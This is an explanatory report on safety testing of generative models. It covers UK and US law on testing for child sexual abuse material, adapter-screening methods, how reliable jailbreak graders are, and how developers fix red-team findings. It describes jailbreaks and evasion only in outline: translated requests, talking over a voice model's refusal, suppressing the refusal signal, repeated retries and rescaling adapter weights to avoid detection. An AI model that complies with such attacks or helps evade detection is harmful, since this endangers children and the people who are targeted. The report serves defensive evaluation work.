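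Besides CSAM offences, the list includes possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults, so authorisation could also help a team that tests for sexual deepfakes. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the power would also cover tests for advice on grooming, which a model could give in text or speech. All the listed offences are British, so the defence wouldn't protect a tester from prosecution in another country.

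The Act leaves the conditions to the regulations and the minister, who can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations may charge testers fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. AISI is to help the Home Office consult experts on conditions that prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

The power to make regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester can use the defence only once the minister has made the regulations and authorised that particular tester. Until then, the ordinary offences apply to that tester in full. Neither the Act nor the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published on 11 May, identifies any regulations or authorised testers.

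The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The factsheet says the offence won't criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. But someone who obtained one of those models to study it would possess an illegal tool, so researchers may need authorisation even if they never generate an image.

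### What the Anderegg ruling means in the United States

In the United States, an image's legality depends on whether it shows a real child, whether it is obscene and what someone does with it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled on private possession on 25 August 2026 in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (LAW.co, 2026).

Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, to make obscene pictures of children who don't exist, and sent such material to a minor. The court upheld the dismissal of one charge, for possessing the pictures at home. It relied on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects possession of obscene material in the home and on a 2002 ruling that rejected the government's arguments for banning virtual CSAM.

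| Conduct | Position in the opinion |
|---|---|
| Possessing CSAM that shows a real child, even at home | The government can make it a crime |
| Possessing obscene pictures of an invented child at home | Protected in Anderegg's circumstances |
| Producing or distributing obscene pictures of an invented child | The charges against Anderegg remain |
| Making or storing such pictures in a company's safety test | Not considered |

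The ruling gives companies little protection, because generating a picture during a test would probably count as production and a company's servers aren't a private home. Testers also can't be sure that a child in a generated picture is invented, because a model may reproduce a face from its training data. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered pictures of real children affect those children's interests and are therefore closer to ordinary CSAM.

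A company might argue that the output of a safety test isn't obscene, because a work is legally obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious scientific value. The opinion doesn't address that argument, and relying on it would be very risky. Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for more guidance, which could change the rule on possession at home.

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter view that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, whatever the tester's intention and even if the attempt fails. Courts have drawn finer distinctions, but developers have good reason to plan their tests around the stricter view.

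### Refusals, separate concepts and classifiers

A developer can test some refusals without generating any images. If a language model checks each request before it reaches the image generator, the team can disconnect the generator, send the language model prohibited requests and count how many it refuses. Lawyers should approve the test first, given the legal uncertainty about attempts to create such images.

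However, this tests only the first layer. The results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed that a prompt check can miss requests that lead to violating pictures, and an innocent-sounding request could plausibly lead to an illegal picture in the same way.

As with childlike voices, testers can check each concept separately, by asking for children in ordinary scenes and, in another test, for sexual images of adults. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that filtering the training data doesn't fully prevent CSAM, because a model can combine the two concepts. Since most general-purpose generators can draw children, a developer that allows adult nudity needs especially strong checks on apparent age.

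The team can measure those checks on lawful pictures, but the results may not hold for the illegal combination. Suppose an age check recognises 95 percent of children in everyday photographs and a nudity check recognises 97 percent of nude adults. If the product blocks a picture only when both checks flag it, and their mistakes are unrelated, it should stop about 92 percent of the illegal pictures. The real share could be much lower, because an age check that works on everyday photographs may do worse on sexual images.

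Another substitute is a classifier that an authorised body has trained or tested on real CSAM. The developer can use it without handling those images. Thorn, an American child-safety charity, offers Safer, which combines a classifier with hashing, a method that compares files with digital fingerprints of known images. Hashing can't recognise a newly generated picture, so the classifier matters more when testing a generator. But *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) warns that output classifiers are hard to validate because their makers rarely disclose the benchmarks. A developer could ask the authorised body to measure both missed CSAM and false alarms on pictures from the type of model being tested.

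### Auditing a model without generating an image

In April 2026, researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn described Gaussian probing, a way to detect models specialised for CSAM without generating any, in *Evaluation without Generation*. A WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, announced the method on 13 July.

The method examines LoRA adapters, small files that change an image model's weights so that it specialises in a person, style or subject. People can share these files easily and add them to an openly available model. An audit works as follows:

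1. Load the adapter into the base model that it modifies.
2. Feed the model random noise without a prompt.
3. Run the steps that would normally turn noise into a picture, and record the activity in chosen internal layers at each step.
4. Average the recordings over the steps and over many samples of noise.
5. Give the averages to a classifier trained on adapters whose purpose is already known.

The system never turns its internal state into a viewable picture. The idea is that training on a subject changes how the model processes even meaningless noise, and that adapters trained on similar material change that processing in similar ways.

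The researchers took about 1,000 adapters for harmless content and adult sexual content from the sharing site CivitAI. Authorised organisations held the CSAM adapters, so the researchers never possessed them. The classifier caught every CSAM adapter for all three base models, but the samples were small. The last column shows the highest true miss rate consistent with a perfect result at 95 percent confidence, if the adapters were a random sample.

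| Base model | CSAM adapters | Caught | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | Up to 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 100% | Up to 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100% | Up to 4% |

The press release describes this result as "100 percent accuracy", but there were false alarms. For FLUX.1-dev, the classifier labelled 4.21 percent of the harmless adapters and 1.90 percent of the adult sexual ones as CSAM. Some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained on CSAM, but Suriyakumar and colleagues treat the flagged harmless ones as errors. At the 4.21 percent rate, a site that screened 10,000 harmless FLUX adapters would wrongly flag about 420. Its staff couldn't check those by generating images, so the site would need a lawful way to review them.

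An uploader could try to avoid detection by rescaling the adapter's weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues simulated this with adult and harmless adapters for SDXL. They measured how well each method ranked the adult adapters above the harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaling lowered the score of a simpler method based on the raw weights from 0.920 to 0.832, but raised the score of Gaussian probing from 0.924 to 0.943. They tested only this kind of evasion and encourage others to look for other kinds.

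A more basic limitation for pre-release testing is that the method can't yet establish whether a company's own new generator can make CSAM. It detects adapters trained directly on the prohibited content, and the researchers leave open whether anything similar would work on a base model alone. A company could still use it to screen customised models uploaded by users.

#### Reading the weights alone

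Africa and colleagues, at AISI, developed an alternative that doesn't run the model. This avoids any argument over whether a partly processed image counts as an attempt to generate one. An adapter's change to each layer is a matrix, and the researchers calculate the direction in which that change pushes the layer's output most strongly. This direction stays the same if the adapter's changes are made stronger or weaker. The researchers join the directions from several layers into one list of numbers per adapter, then train a simple classifier on these lists.

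To keep the training material lawful, the researchers used synthetic faces and tested for apparent age. On 300 adapters trained on faces that looked like children, youths or adults, the classifier scored 0.993 on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. When the researchers hid the age behind a secret trigger word, the overall score fell to 0.83, but the score for children was still 0.96. The classifier made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and textures.

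These are good results for age, but an adapter for illustrating children's books could look like a child adapter too. Africa and colleagues didn't test the classifier on CSAM adapters, so its ability to recognise the combination of children and sexual content is unknown. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade detection, which they haven't described publicly.

### Guidance for developers and hosting sites

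*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (July 2026), from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends lawful substitutes where direct tests aren't possible. It advises companies to involve child-safety and legal experts, test in several languages and modalities, and repeat the red teaming when a product changes significantly.

Companies also need a procedure for illegal images that appear unexpectedly. According to the Tech Coalition, they must report CSAM found during red teaming or model training to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) or the relevant authority. The group has produced a reporting template that labels material as coming from tests, so that investigators don't look for a suspect or victim in the usual way.

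NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to the press release on Gaussian probing. Because companies have to report their own discoveries, a rise in reports could partly reflect more testing. The Tech Coalition similarly says that the number of failures in a test has to be read alongside the number of attempts, since 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a much higher rate than 500 in 10 million. It argues that judging companies by their number of failures could discourage them from testing thoroughly or publishing the results.

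AISI and Thorn have also published a safety protocol for developers and for sites that host models. It covers safer design, monitoring, access controls and responses to misuse, and it lists detecting CSAM in training data and outputs as an unsolved problem. The protocol is meant to complement the UK testing scheme by guiding what companies do with test results. AISI cautions that testing a base model before release can't fully prevent misuse, because offenders can adapt openly available models and run them on their own computers.

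### Whether testing should be compulsory

The UK scheme allows authorised organisations to test but doesn't require developers to take part. In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said that testing "cannot be optional" and called for a mandatory duty on developers. Companies with the weakest safeguards have the most to lose from a test, so a voluntary scheme will probably attract mainly those that already take the problem seriously.

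There are also strong arguments against authorising testers widely. More testers would mean more illegal images, more people exposed to them and more places from which images or successful prompts could leak. The Home Office acknowledges in its memorandum that a tester might seriously breach the safety conditions, and a fine might not deter a large company. Someone could also seek authorisation as cover for abuse, so the government would have to vet individual staff as well as organisations.

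The government could require developers to submit certain models to a few authorised testers, who would report whether the safeguards failed but not hand over the images. That seems better than authorising every company to run these tests, though a small group of testers could delay releases and would need access to confidential models. Developers could still run the lawful tests themselves and fix obvious problems first, which should reduce how many illegal images the authorised testers produce.

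Ministers might be able to require testing without another Act of Parliament. According to the law firm Wiggin, the 2026 Act also lets them make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content. They have not decided whether to use that power to require testing, and a requirement would be hard to enforce against anonymous developers or companies with no presence in the UK.

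## Judging outputs and counting violations

A round of testing can produce thousands of pictures, recordings and transcripts. Before anyone can report a violation rate, someone has to decide which are violations, and how they decide can affect the rate more than changing the model does.

A Microsoft study shows the usual steps. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, collected 1,250 answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 to prompts covering sex, hate, violence and self-harm, with content filtering off. Annotators used written definitions to score the severity of each prompt and each answer from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the pairs, and two more reviewers helped settle disagreements. One of the original annotators then used the resulting guidance to label the other 679. This saved a lot of work, but any misunderstanding by that annotator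 would affect more than half of the labels.

The annotators found some harm in 141 answers, or 11.3 percent. They rated the harm low in 95 of these, medium in 39 and high in only 7. The overall percentage doesn't show this spread, so developers should report a count for each severity level in the test plan. They should also save each output with its prompt, the model version, the active safeguards and the grader's verdict, so they can regrade old outputs if the criterion changes.

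### Failing to refuse and causing harm

The simplest grader searches each answer for refusal phrases and counts a violation if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and gave refusals a score of zero. One attack translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, then translated the answers of three small models back into English. The attack succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases by the phrase list, but only 2.7 percent by the language model's scores.

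The researchers read the final answers from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 merely repeated the request in English, without refusing it or helping with it. The model had apparently taken the request as a translation exercise.

Phrase lists can also miss violations. One widely used list includes the word "never", so a full set of dangerous instructions with the warning "never do this indoors" would count as a refusal.

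For an image generator, the same mistake would be counting every picture as a violation. In the test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, the main model, Sunburst, turned 77.0 percent of the adversarial prompts into harmless pictures, and unsafe pictures got past the checks on another 1.09 percent. A grader that checked only whether the user got a picture would report a violation rate of 78 percent.

The team also has to decide whether instructions for something dangerous count as a violation if they wouldn't work. They probably should in a test of refusals, because the model complied and might get the details right next time, but probably not in a test of how much the model could help a criminal.

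### Eight graders and the same answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the grading model to decide what counted as harm.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers gave eight graders the same 2,080 answers. Two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, produced these answers to 520 harmful requests, each tried with two attacks. The paper's first author labelled the 1,040 answers from one of the attacks, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to each request. The author had set the criterion after a pilot and couldn't see the graders' verdicts while labelling.

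Under that criterion, an answer to a request about weapons or hacking was a violation if the model agreed and gave steps, even if they wouldn't fully work. An answer to a request for fake news or insults was a violation only if it could cause harm, so an obvious joke didn't count. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce, the author recorded no violation.

The author found 48 violations. The table compares the author's labels with those from six of the graders. "Missed" and "added" count the answers, across both models, on which the grader disagreed with the author.

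| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Missed | Added | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
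| GPT-4o, yes or no, written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. The moderation tool agreed with the author on 960 of 1,040 answers, or 92.3 percent, but kappa was only 0.21. Both labelled about 95 percent of the answers harmless, so they would have agreed about 90.3 percent of the time by chance.

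The moderation tool's total of 58 violations was also close to the author's 48, but only 13 answers were counted in both. A developer that compared only the two rates would have missed nearly all of this disagreement.

All eight graders agreed on 928 answers, almost all of them harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 violations, so the violation rate depended mostly on disputed answers.

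The choice of grader also changed which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look better, largely because it missed answers to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool made Llama 3 look worse because it judged the answer without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The author's labels showed little difference between the models.

The same scores can produce different violation rates depending on the cutoff. The researchers found a rate of 4.6 percent when they counted scores of 3 or more on GPT-4o's 1–5 scale as violations, and 1.3 percent when they counted only scores of 5.

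Despite these problems, the second attack, which suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal, had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first, depending on the grader. The study is weaker evidence about which grader is best, because one person supplied all the human labels and another might have judged violations differently. It also used only English text.

### Checking a grader's mistakes

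More structured grading seems to help. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six graders on two sets of text answers with human labels. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each one. It matched the human labels on 92.3 percent of one set and 95.2 percent of the other. The researchers who made JADES also made one of the sets, but JADES did best on both.

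JailbreakBench, which prompts a model for a single overall verdict, was right 85.5 percent of the time on the second set, but a grader that called every answer a failed attack would have been right 77.9 percent of the time. About a third of the violations JailbreakBench reported were false alarms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Human reviewers checked 6,642 outputs that an automated grader had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22 percent) were. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) On a balanced selection of these outputs, four other graders did little better than chance. The selection left out everything the original grader had passed, including most plain refusals, so graders should do better on a full set of outputs. But a violation rate counts flagged outputs, so false alarms still inflate it.

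Adding more model graders may not fix this, because for some requests the graders in that study were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. People need to check a sample of the outputs, including some that all the graders agree on.

When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as in the example of GPT-4o's voice check. A grader's false alarms also raise the violation rate it reports:

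reported rate = share of violations caught × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 1 percent of outputs are violations, and the grader catches 90 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of acceptable outputs. The measured violation rate will be 0.9 + 1.98, or about 2.9 percent, and most of the flagged outputs will be acceptable.

Hu and colleagues found this problem with a GPT-5 grader. It labelled 93.4 percent of the answers correctly in each category, but only 23 percent of its harm flags were correct, and it caught only 48 percent of the harm that people found. Educational or explanatory answers caused many of the errors. The grader did much better on the prompts, where harm was more common and 82 percent of its flags were correct.

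Checking only the flagged outputs would correct the false alarms but not show how many violations the grader missed. A team should also check a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed. If people check 300 of these and find no violations, the true share could still be about 1 percent, or about 100 missed violations among 10,000 passed outputs.

The grader must also follow the developer's own policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as graders and found the models unlikely to change their verdicts when given a safety definition that conflicted with their existing one. A developer can test for this by reversing one rule in the policy and having the grader judge the same outputs again. If the verdicts stay the same, the grader probably isn't applying that rule.

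### Grading pictures and sound

Answers to prompts with pictures are harder for people to grade than answers to text prompts. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, had two native speakers rate answers from five models. The raters' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for similar scores, was 0.81 for text prompts and 0.68 for prompts with pictures. A third person settled the disagreements.

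The raters used a five-point scale. A score of 1 meant a severe violation, 2 meant a milder one, 3 meant a safe but useless answer, and 4 and 5 meant a safe and useful answer. This kept the researchers from treating every harmless answer as a success. Many answers to prompts with pictures were too short or confused to help.

The two model graders in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, caught only 24 to 34 percent of the violations. Giving GPT-4o the picture and an example of a good answer raised its share to 70 percent, but then only 30 percent of its flags were correct. It began marking down safe replies, such as a curt "no", because they were less detailed than the example. GPT-4o also scored answers from GPT-5, a model from the same company, higher than people did, and scored two of the three open models too harshly.

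Graders' accuracy varies with the material they judge. In *DailySafe* (2026), a newer grader, Claude Opus 5.5, matched people's safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations that included images. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), automatic labels matched the majority view of three people on 86 percent of captions and 81 percent of pictures. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier for text and images, scored 0.0025 out of 1 at detecting weapons in pictures. A developer should therefore test a grader on the same kind of output it will grade.

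Graders can judge a voice model's reply by its topic rather than by what the model did with it. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a model grader's judgments with people's on 500 replies from audio models. The grader raised 43 false alarms and missed 3 violations. The paper concludes that its reported violation rates are upper bounds. That is reasonable for those models, but a different grader or set of replies could produce more misses.

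Human judges also make mistakes. In a small study for *LALM-as-a-Judge*, five listeners detected 90 percent of the mildest violations in spoken conversations and all violations in the top three of five severity levels. They also flagged about 15 percent of the safe conversations as unsafe. When they agreed that a conversation was unsafe, their severity score was within one level of the intended severity 83.5 percent of the time. Small differences in severity scores between two versions of a model may therefore come from the listeners.

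Graders that listen to audio can be influenced by irrelevant cues. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that six speech graders consistently gave louder recordings better scores. The graders were rating quality, so the effect on safety verdicts is unknown, but testers can easily set all recordings to the same volume before grading.

### Scale's two scores

Scale AI, which red teams models for AI developers, scores the request and the response separately. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 24 November 2026) explains the method.

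Graders first read only the prompt and judge what the user asked for, which Scale calls the request posture. They do this before reading the response because a dangerous answer can make an ordinary question look malicious in hindsight. They then judge capability uplift, meaning how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who receives working code only has to choose the target.

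The two scores together determine a severity level from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). A working scanner for security flaws is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. If a request names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method. Graders also judge the whole conversation, because several harmless-looking answers can add up to a working tool.

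In September, Scale tested six models for cyber misuse with 1,849 human-written prompts. A language model counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, an open-weight one, produced violations on 44 percent of the prompts. All the closed models stayed below 16 percent, and the two best were under 1 percent. These figures provide no evidence about how the models handle voices or pictures.

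Part of the method should still work for other modalities. A grader could judge a photograph and the requested edit before seeing the result. Capability uplift is a less useful measure for sexual deepfakes, because the user doesn't need anything beyond the image to cause harm. Graders could instead score how recognisable the person is and how real the picture looks.

Scoring prompts and answers separately can also reveal harm that the user didn't ask for. Hu and colleagues found 40 answers that were more severe than their prompts, and 32 of those prompts were completely safe. A developer that scored only the answers wouldn't know that harmless requests had led to some of them.

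### Small numbers in the ChatGPT Images 2.5 results

OpenAI published percentages for each category of its ChatGPT Images 2.5 test but not the number of prompts. Readers can estimate some of the numbers by finding a total that fits every percentage in a category. The extremism results fit 39 prompts, since 84.6 percent is 33 out of 39 and 2.56 percent is 1 out of 39. The sexual content results fit 193. Multiples of these totals would also fit, but the calculations below use the smallest ones.

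Sunburst let no extremist pictures through in 39 prompts, but a model with a fairly high violation rate could also get zero in a test this small. If the true rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of no violations is (1 − *p*)³⁹. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives *p* = 7.4 percent, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit. So the result is compatible with a model that fails about one such prompt in 14. With 78 prompts and no violations, the limit would be 3.8 percent. To get the limit below 1 percent, OpenAI would need 299 prompts without a violation.

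The percentages for sexual content work out to one violation by Sunburst and four by the older model, Images 2.0. The apparent 75 percent improvement is based on very few pictures.

OpenAI gave both models the same prompts, so it could compare them with an exact McNemar test. This test considers only the discordant prompts, where one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that passed a discordant prompt.

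OpenAI didn't publish how the models' failures overlapped, so there are two possibilities:

- If Sunburst's one failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, the discordant counts are 0 and 3. The chance of three tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)³, so p = 0.25.
- If Sunburst failed on a different prompt, the counts are 1 and 4. The chance of a split at least that uneven in five tosses is 2 × (1 + 5)/32, so p = 0.375.

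Both p-values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a perfect score for Sunburst in this category would not have shown a significant improvement, because the counts would have been 0 and 4, with p = 0.125. It takes at least six discordant prompts, all favouring the same model, to get below 0.05. The lack of a significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that the two models are equally safe.

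The same caution applies when a model appears to do worse. For wrongdoing, the violation rate rose from 2.45 percent with Images 2.0 to 2.86 percent with Sunburst. Those rates are consistent with six and seven violations in 245 prompts, a net difference of one picture.

OpenAI also didn't adjust for the number of comparisons it made. It compared two new models with the old one on three outcomes, overall and in each of nine categories, for a total of 60 comparisons. If the models were all the same, up to about three of these would be significant by chance. OpenAI marked 12 as significant, so some of the differences are probably real. All 12 concern how often the models produced safe pictures or the safeguards blocked an attempt, and none concerns how often an unsafe picture got through.

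### How retries change the result

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has a 1.09 percent chance of producing an unsafe picture, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one unsafe picture in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0109)¹⁰⁰, or about 67 percent.

Attempts are seldom independent, though. The 1.09 percent is an average over many prompts, and some prompts are much more likely to work than others. The table shows the share of prompts that would eventually produce a violation under three assumptions, all with the same average violation rate on the first attempt.

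| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1.09% of the time | 1.09% | 10.4% | 67% |
| A tenth of prompts work 10.9% of the time, the rest never | 1.09% | 6.8% | 10% |
| 1.09% of prompts always work, the rest never | 1.09% | 1.09% | 1.09% |

Running each prompt once can't show which assumption is closest to the truth, so testers have to repeat the prompts and record the results for each one separately. Real attackers also change their wording after a failure, which could make the next attempt more likely to work.

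Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by sending Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times. None had worked on a single attempt in the main experiment. After 100 attempts, the model grader flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42 percent. The phrase list counted every request as a success, partly because some answers were incoherent.

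Grading mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as violations do. If a grader wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one answer for about 39.5 percent of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if the model never produces a violation. Testers who allow many retries should therefore have a person confirm a flagged violation before counting it.

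Unequal numbers of attempts can also make one attack look better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that reported success rates of 89 percent for its own attack and 31 percent for a rival, after generating 392 answers per request with its own attack and one with the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated ordinary harmful requests 50 times on an older model, with a setting that made its answers unusually varied. Without any special attack, at least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. A new attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

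### Rates in ordinary use and across companies

OpenAI warns that its image test results don't represent how often similar prompts occur in real traffic. Outsiders can't convert the results into a rate for ordinary users, because they don't know what share of requests resemble the test prompts, and harmless requests can also lead to violations. If one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts (an invented share), 1.09 percent of those produced an unsafe picture that reached the user, and no other request did, the overall rate would be about one in 92,000.

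Violation rates from different companies aren't comparable because the companies use different criteria, prompts, graders and numbers of attempts. Even within OpenAI, the two GPT-Live test sets gave opposite results on emotional reliance.

Some supposedly harmful prompts don't ask for a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts from an earlier study and found questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous on this test, though most of its answers might be allowed.

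Using the same prompts and grader for every model removes some of these differences, but the grader may make different mistakes on each model's outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that both produce violations half the time. A grader that is right 80 percent of the time on each could report violation rates of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other if it tends to miss the first system's violations and raise false alarms about the second. Comparing products therefore requires human labels for a sample of each product's outputs, as well as the same prompts and number of attempts.

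## What is done with the findings

Once a grader has confirmed a violation, the developer has to find its cause, fix it and decide whether the model is ready for release. Suppose a tester asks a voice assistant for sexual role-play. The assistant begins to refuse, the tester talks over the refusal, and the assistant complies. The developer's response should depend on how often this failure happens and which part of the system allowed it.

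### From a report to a cause

The team first replays the tester's audio to see how often it causes a violation. With a full-duplex model, the replay has to keep the original timing, because a slightly later interruption might let the assistant finish refusing. If 20 replays produce four violations, the team records a rate of 20 percent. It should also keep reports of failures it can't reproduce at first, since a rare failure may not appear in 20 replays.

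Testers may report the same problem in different words. Merging their reports saves work, but it's easy to merge problems that need different fixes. For example, one tester might get the model into a role-play by interrupting it, and another might get the same role-play by uploading a picture. A fix for interruptions wouldn't help with the picture. One way to decide is to make the same change to both attempts, such as removing the interruption, and merge the reports only if both failures disappear. The team should keep the original recordings because it will need them as test cases.

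A merged finding should take its severity from the worst output in the group. The number of reports is a poor guide, because five testers who received the same example in their instructions may all report the same trivial failure. Severity and replay rate also need separate entries, or a rare but very serious violation could rank near the bottom of the list.

To find out which layer failed, the team can run the saved recording through the system one part at a time.

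| Observation | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The model complies when the outer checks are off | Refusal training |
| The output check passes the saved answer | The classifier |
| The output check flags the saved answer, but the user heard it anyway | Timing, or the link between the check and the product |
| The failure occurs in the app but not in the testing tool | A difference in configuration |

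Configuration faults are easy to overlook. Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI ran it silently on a small share of real voice sessions while users heard only the older model. Uberti and Malkani (2026) report in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that this exposed differences between the systems the company had tested and those it had deployed. They don't say that any safeguard was affected, but a filter that is on during testing can't protect users if it is off in the product.

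### Comparing the fixes

A developer can respond to a finding in several ways, and the fastest are usually the bluntest.

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training | Slow, because it creates a new version to test | Every product that uses the new version | May change answers on other subjects |
| Training on synthetic examples built from the finding | Quick to prepare, but still needs a training run | Similar requests, including some that no tester tried | The model may learn to refuse anything that resembles the examples |
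| Input or output classifier | Fast if a suitable one exists | Products that run the classifier | False alarms and added delay |
| Product restriction | Often a matter of changing a setting | Everyone who uses that product | Harmless uses disappear too |
| Account enforcement | Fast, but only after someone has misused the product | Users whom the developer catches | Wrongful bans, and the first victim has already suffered |
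| Delay | Immediate | Everyone waiting for the model | Users go without the improvements, and the flaw still needs a fix |

OpenAI combined several of these measures for music in 2024. According to the GPT-4o system card, it trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content, adapted some text filters to audio and built filters to block music in the output. For the limited alpha release of Advanced Voice Mode, it also instructed the model not to sing, which ruled out lullabies and birthday songs as well as copyrighted hits. This made sense for a small trial, since OpenAI could see how well the filters worked before it let the model sing. The filters were still necessary because the model might not follow the instruction.

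OpenAI relied on training to stop the model from identifying speakers by their voices. A filter that reads transcripts would struggle to tell whether the model said "Abraham Lincoln" because it recognised a quotation, which is acceptable, or a voice, which is a violation. Imitation of the user's voice is easier to detect from the sound, so OpenAI added a classifier as well as training the model. OpenAI also ran a text classifier on transcripts of both the user and the model, but blocked the output only for certain high-severity categories. This stops fewer harmless conversations, but leaves the model's refusals as the main defence against milder violations.

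Developers can also filter the data used in the first stage of training. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o, but found that most of the effective testing and fixes come later, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. Filtering would also be far too slow to fix a problem that testers find a month before launch.

Account enforcement works best against abuse that takes many attempts. OpenAI (2025) said that the teams that write its usage policies also monitor use, act against violations and pass what they learn to the safety teams. With GPT-Live, the company may also degrade the service for people who repeatedly try to misuse it in the biological and chemical domain. These measures do little to stop someone who wants one fake nude of a classmate, because the harm may be done before anyone reviews the account.

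A fix may not reach every product that has the flaw. If OpenAI fixed a flaw in GPT-Live by retraining its own background model, an outside developer's app that used another company's background model wouldn't get the fix. The team should list the affected products and confirm the fix in each one.

When testers find a serious flaw close to launch, it seems best for the developer to add a restriction or a filter first and train the model afterwards. The developer can then lift the restriction and test again. If the developer skips the training, the filter is the only defence, and anyone who gets around it will find the flaw still there.

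### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

OpenAI created several quantitative evaluations in response to the GPT-4o testers' data. Software or people graded the answers against fixed criteria, such as whether they violated policy or whether the model refused. OpenAI sometimes used what it had learned to generate synthetic training data on a specific problem. It also replayed some of the testers' material in a variety of voices to check that its safeguards still worked.

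A team could turn the interrupted refusal into a test like this:

1. Save the original recording, the timing of the interruption and a description of the correct response.
2. Create variations that change the voice, the language, the wording or the moment of the interruption.
3. Add permitted counterparts, such as a user who interrupts the refusal to ask for relationship advice instead.
4. Have people check a sample, because some variations will no longer ask for anything prohibited.
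5. Set some cases aside and keep them out of training.
6. Decide what counts as a pass, then run the test on every later version.

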